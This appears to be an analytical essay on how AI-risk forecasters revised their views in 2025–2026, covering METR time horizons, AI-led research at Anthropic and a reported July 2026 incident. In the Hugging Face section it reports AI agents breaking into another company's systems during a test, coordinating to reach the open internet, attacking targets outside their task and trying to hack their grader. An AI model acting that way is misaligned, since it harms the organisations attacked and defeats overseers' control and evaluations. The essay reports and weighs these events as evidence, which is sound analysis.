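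In the summer of 2026 an incident came close to part of this description. insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. METR, which investigated independently, described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

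These findings do not meet the wording of the question. Gaining access to someone else's computers might count as acquiring resources, but a "yes" also requires evidence that an AI can copy itself and keep running when people try to stop it. The reported findings concern a break-in and coordination between agents, so a reader who treats the incident as settling the crux is assuming abilities that METR did not report. The question remains open, and evaluators have until the end of 2029 to answer it.

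Time without a "yes" is also evidence, but its strength depends on when a person expected one. Suppose a concerned participant in 2023 gave a 20% chance of a "yes" before 2030 and thought it equally likely to come at any time in that period. If none had come by about halfway through, the chance should have fallen to about 11%. Someone who expected the danger to come from the much more capable models of 2028 and 2029 should hardly have changed their mind by then.

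The other cruxes can be judged only loosely:

- The skeptics had said that they would learn most from hearing that superforecasters had become more worried. Superforecasters now expect more powerful AI sooner, but the panel's results don't show that they expect more catastrophes.
- The concerned group would have been reassured if at least three of five well-known safety researchers had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. The most prominent statements of autumn 2026 pointed the other way. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.
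- Participants had also considered a world in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Nothing of that kind had happened by late 2026.

In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, meaning that participants on both sides had said in advance that such news would not change their forecasts of catastrophe by much. The most visible forecasting failure of the following years was about capabilities. The skeptics could therefore have been badly wrong about test scores and, by their own account, still have had no reason to move far from their 0.12% forecast of catastrophe.

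### Short-run skill and long-run premises

The skeptics' low forecasts rested partly on beliefs that a programming score doesn't test, such as the difficulty of killing every human. But rapid progress does count against another of their arguments, that 2100 is too soon. Skeptics who relied heavily on that argument should have become more worried since 2022, while those who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone could consistently have kept their forecasts unchanged.

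People can also disagree about what follows from the same measurement. In a pilot survey with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society in several hypothetical scenarios where AI research sped up. METR had observed that some people think AI that can do its own research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic. Better measurements of AI's research ability would not settle that disagreement.

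Long-run forecasts are also less stable than short-run ones. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that cheap AI able to fully replace human labour would arrive by 2070. In the tournament, the median was 20.5% for Bostrom declaring AGI by 2050, even though that date is earlier. Hadshar notes another inconsistency in the survey. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but 38% agreed that it would arise within about the same period. When a change of wording affects answers this much, a difference of a few points between two surveys may mean nothing.

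More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but they may not show clearly which group forecast better. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would declare by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. A declaration would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9. Both groups thought he probably wouldn't make one, and that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 99/91, or about 1.09, which is almost no evidence.

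Some critics think the long-run forecasts should be given no weight. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people normally trust probabilities because a tested method produced them, and that no such method exists for AI extinction. One of its two writers, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises the institute's panel and values it highly, so he does not object to forecasting in general. His argument applies equally to a skeptic's 0.1% and a concerned forecaster's 25%.

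Specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026). But when the institute tested models about a year earlier on conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse. Cruxes are conditional questions, so a strong record on elections and economic data doesn't show how well a forecaster, human or AI, can judge what a crux implies for 2100.

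The institute's newest project tries to connect forecasts that people can score with the larger risks they want to understand. Launched in September 2026, the Automated AI Risk Outlook uses AI models to forecast disasters of different sizes. Harford reports that the models gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. The project also forecasts much smaller losses of life and money, and people can check those forecasts soon enough to score them. If AI causes many small accidents before any large one, predicting the small ones well is some reason to trust a forecaster about the large one. The concerned participants who feared a sudden loss of control do not expect smaller accidents to come first.

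## The same results and incidents read in two ways

People agreed about what had happened in much of the AI news of 2025 and 2026 but disagreed about what it meant, so these events didn't show whose forecast was nearer, as the close of a forecasting question does. Three of these disagreements took place largely in writing, which makes it easier to find the belief that separated the two sides. They concern how long a task AI can finish, how much of AI research AI now does, and a break-in by AI agents in July 2026. The people involved wrote mostly about the pace of progress, so their positions don't correspond neatly to the 2023 groups' forecasts of extinction.

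### How long a task AI can finish

METR fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length, and its headline time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the best models' time horizons as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at about 16 hours, roughly the longest its tasks could measure.

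The AI Futures Project relies on METR's trend more than most forecasters do. Its leaders wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They said METR's trend had flaws but was the best single piece of evidence for this kind of forecast.

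The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May, within days of METR publishing the Mythos figure, in response to the alarm it had caused. He accepted that Mythos was very good at coding but objected to what people inferred from that. He argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. He thought much of the recent gain came from giving models tools such as code interpreters, and that such methods work best where a program can check the answer. He also compared people who extend the curve indefinitely to parents who see a baby double its weight in four months and expect it to keep doubling until college.

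Marcus is right that the success threshold matters. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. But the trend is no slower at the stricter threshold. Between Opus 4.5 and the Mythos preview, the 50% horizon rose about threefold, while the 80% horizon rose about sevenfold, to 3 hours 6 minutes. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. Nobody has the equivalent curve at 95% or 99%, the success rates that would matter to a business that wanted to leave AI unsupervised.

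Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further and attacks the measurements themselves, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers. The AI Futures forecasters also accept some criticism of this sort. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will get faster.

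In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of about a year, and that the horizon was doubling every four months. If a working year is 2,000 hours, getting there from Mythos's three hours takes a little over nine doublings, or about three years. That would put the automated coder in mid-2029, a year later than his median. His forecast therefore depends on the doublings speeding up, or on companies having much better models in-house than the ones METR had measured. Marcus assumes that growth will eventually slow. The points on the graph so far fit either assumption fairly well.

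They also differ on whether skill at software is good evidence about anything else. Clark notes that many of an AI researcher's tasks would take a person a few hours, so a model that can handle a few hours of coding can start to help build its successor. For someone who believes this, a 16-hour horizon is strong evidence that much more powerful AI is close. Marcus would expect coding to improve faster than other abilities whether or not broad superintelligence was near, so for him the same result is weak evidence on that question, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

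Kokotajlo's April update may count some evidence twice. He cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With time horizons doubling every four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier. But his forecast already included Opus 4.6's time horizon. Counting the model again is justified only if he saw something in it that METR's tasks miss, which is possible, since coding agents were then spreading very quickly.

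Marcus made a checkable guess that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the percentage of a set of online jobs that AI can do. Clark cites Ajeya Cotra's view that it would not be unreasonable to expect AI to do tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra works at METR, but the tasks METR was using in May could not have confirmed that figure.

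### How much of AI research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures are only as reliable as the models' judgment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He thought this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

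The futurist Ramez Naam replied to the general idea two weeks later in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also using Anthropic's data. He pointed out that in Anthropic's graph, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. Amodei's case depends on how fast the share is rising and Naam's on how much people still do, and both men describe the graph accurately.

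Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, suppose that every 1% improvement in AI helps researchers find a further 0.2%, which helps them find another 0.04%, and so on. The gains shrink at each step and add up to 1.25%. If each 1% led to another 1% or more, the gains would never die out. If Naam's estimate is right, AI speeds up its own development noticeably without causing an intelligence explosion.

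His best evidence came from OpenAI, which had published how often its models finished real internal research tasks without help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded only 86% of the time. The 80% horizon on this work was about 15 minutes and hardly changed between January and July. By METR's measure, the best models had 80% horizons of several hours.

The two measures count time differently, however. METR's times are for a skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. In a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam put the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three or four times, which equals less than two years of growth at the slowest rate anyone in this argument expects, or less than nine months if the horizon doubles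 every four months. The flat line from January to July is harder to dismiss, since a horizon that doubled every four months would have nearly tripled in that time. Researchers may have given the models harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some progress, but that is a guess.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

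That guess depends on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

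Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true, a speed-up of only 1.9 times would suggest that something other than labour was holding the work back, as Naam believes. If the staff were exaggerating, which seems likely, self-reports are a poor way to forecast the next year. The AI Futures group uses such reports in one of its extrapolations but warns that they may be too optimistic.

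METR also judges the speed of AI progress separately from its danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who cite METR as proof that disaster is near, or that the alarm is misplaced, leave out one of these conclusions.

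### What METR's report changed

The AI Futures Project changed its mind the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down much. They use the term for the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed, they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

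Naam still thought an explosion wasn't close. In September, one of his arguments had been that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but by November he accepted that Anthropic had sped up, and attributed much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. Lorica's figure of 1.4 gives his explanation some support. If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.3. That would not be surprising, since Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

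The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unimpressed by people who changed their minds in November, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. "Did you need three people from METR" to believe it, he asked in *Quickly, There's No Time*. His complaint is fair for people who had trusted the company's figures, who should have changed their minds in September. But readers who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating had good reason to wait for an outsider.

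There were grounds for suspicion because Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei's industry police itself.

Trust also matters in the dispute over the redactions, which Naam called irresponsible. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responding to METR's report. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. A company would want to hide these details whether it had a real and dangerous acceleration or was protecting ordinary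 trade secrets, so an outsider can infer very little from the redactions.

The readings differ partly because people have different evidence. Zvi notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. That is much harder to argue when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders who doubted the acceleration before November weren't necessarily misreading the evidence, because some of it was not public.

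Even with complete data on the past year, forecasters would still disagree about the next one. The economics writer Noah Smith sets out the main arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on Noahpinion. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, because each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a human.

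How much progress 50 times the research labour would bring depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If progress rises with research labour raised to some power, 50 times the labour gives about 3 times the progress at a power of 0.3 and about 15 times at a power of 0.7. Garicano and Imas would expect something nearer the low end, and Patel something nearer the high end or above it. Neither side can estimate the power from existing data with any confidence, because no company has yet had 50 times the researchers with everything else unchanged.

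### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills.

Amodei's other reason to slow down was the break-in. He described a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual agents for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading it. He accepted that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But he thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic, and that in 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

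The alternative is that the incident was mainly a failure of the people running the test. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says the hacks of 2026 might show "autonomous behavior from an uncontrollable technology" or old-fashioned negligence across the industry. He doesn't choose between these explanations or say who holds which view. Anthropic's smaller incidents make negligence somewhat plausible, because they happened during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

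Negligence can explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked something they had no instructions to attack. Anyone who treats the incident as only a security lapse has to believe that well-behaved agents would have done much the same in the same badly built test. If well-behaved agents would break in 60% of the time and badly behaved ones 90%, the likelihood ratio in favour of dangerous tendencies is only 1.5. If well-behaved agents would break in 5% of the time, the ratio is 18. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by running different models through a sealed copy of the test. The 5% figure seems more natural because the agents went well outside their task, though an agent assigned only to hack things is an odd case from which to judge AI in general.

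The negligence reading is also reassuring only if one expects companies to learn from the embarrassment. The concerned group argued in 2023 that companies were already careless and would remain so under commercial pressure. For someone who holds that view, a company losing track of its agents during a safety test is bad news whatever the agents were like.

Amodei's forecast also assumes that capabilities will grow faster than companies can correct this kind of behaviour, which he doesn't treat as inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. So what the incident means for the long run depends partly on how people react to it.

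OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The public response of 2023 had reassured three of the concerned forecasters, and someone who reasoned as they did could have finished the summer of 2026 slightly less worried than before the break-in. METR's November report would then have made that person more worried, since Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for restraint.

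Smith doubts that pacing would achieve much even if Amodei is right. Halving the rate of progress might delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, and he doesn't believe safety research could keep up once one began. Two people can therefore agree on what the July incident shows about AI and still disagree about whether to slow AI development.

### Who changed position, and what would count against them

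| Person | Earlier position | Later position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher around 2030 | 2027 | METR's November report |
| Kokotajlo | 50% chance of one before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | METR's November report |
| Amodei | Pausing AI in 2023 made little sense | Slow the pace of progress | Faster progress since summer, and the Hugging Face incident |
| Naam | No sign yet of faster progress | Anthropic has sped up, but an explosion isn't close | METR's report and data from inside OpenAI and Google |

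The AI Futures forecasters did several things that Jervis recommended. They published their probabilities in August, so anyone could see in November that something they had given less than a 4% chance had happened. They then asked why their model had been wrong, where many of Tetlock's experts would have looked for an excuse. This was probably easier for them because the surprise went in the direction of the scenario that had made them well known. A result showing no acceleration would have been a harder test of their willingness to change their minds.

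Their dates also moved earlier in April, in August (slightly) and in November. Repeated changes in the same direction can mean that forecasters are reacting too little each time. Three in a row would happen by chance one time in eight if each direction were equally likely, so this is only a hint. Zvi described the same problem when he complained that people were correcting an earlier failure to update, though he also worries that some have now gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

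The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition is reasonable because several companies have said they support pacing. But if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, it will be tempting to blame whatever slowing there has been, much as Tetlock's experts blamed unmet conditions. The forecasters could avoid this by saying now how large a slowdown would excuse a miss.

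Naam wrote in September that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be the next to do so. His argument would weaken if models inside AI companies began finishing much longer research tasks on their own. In November he put the length of such tasks at OpenAI at 16 minutes for 80% success. If that length started doubling every four months, it would pass two hours within a year, casting serious doubt on his claim that real research lags far behind the benchmarks. If it were still around half an hour at the end of 2027, the AI Futures forecast would almost certainly have failed. OpenAI has published these figures twice in three months, so the public may be able to see which side is right.
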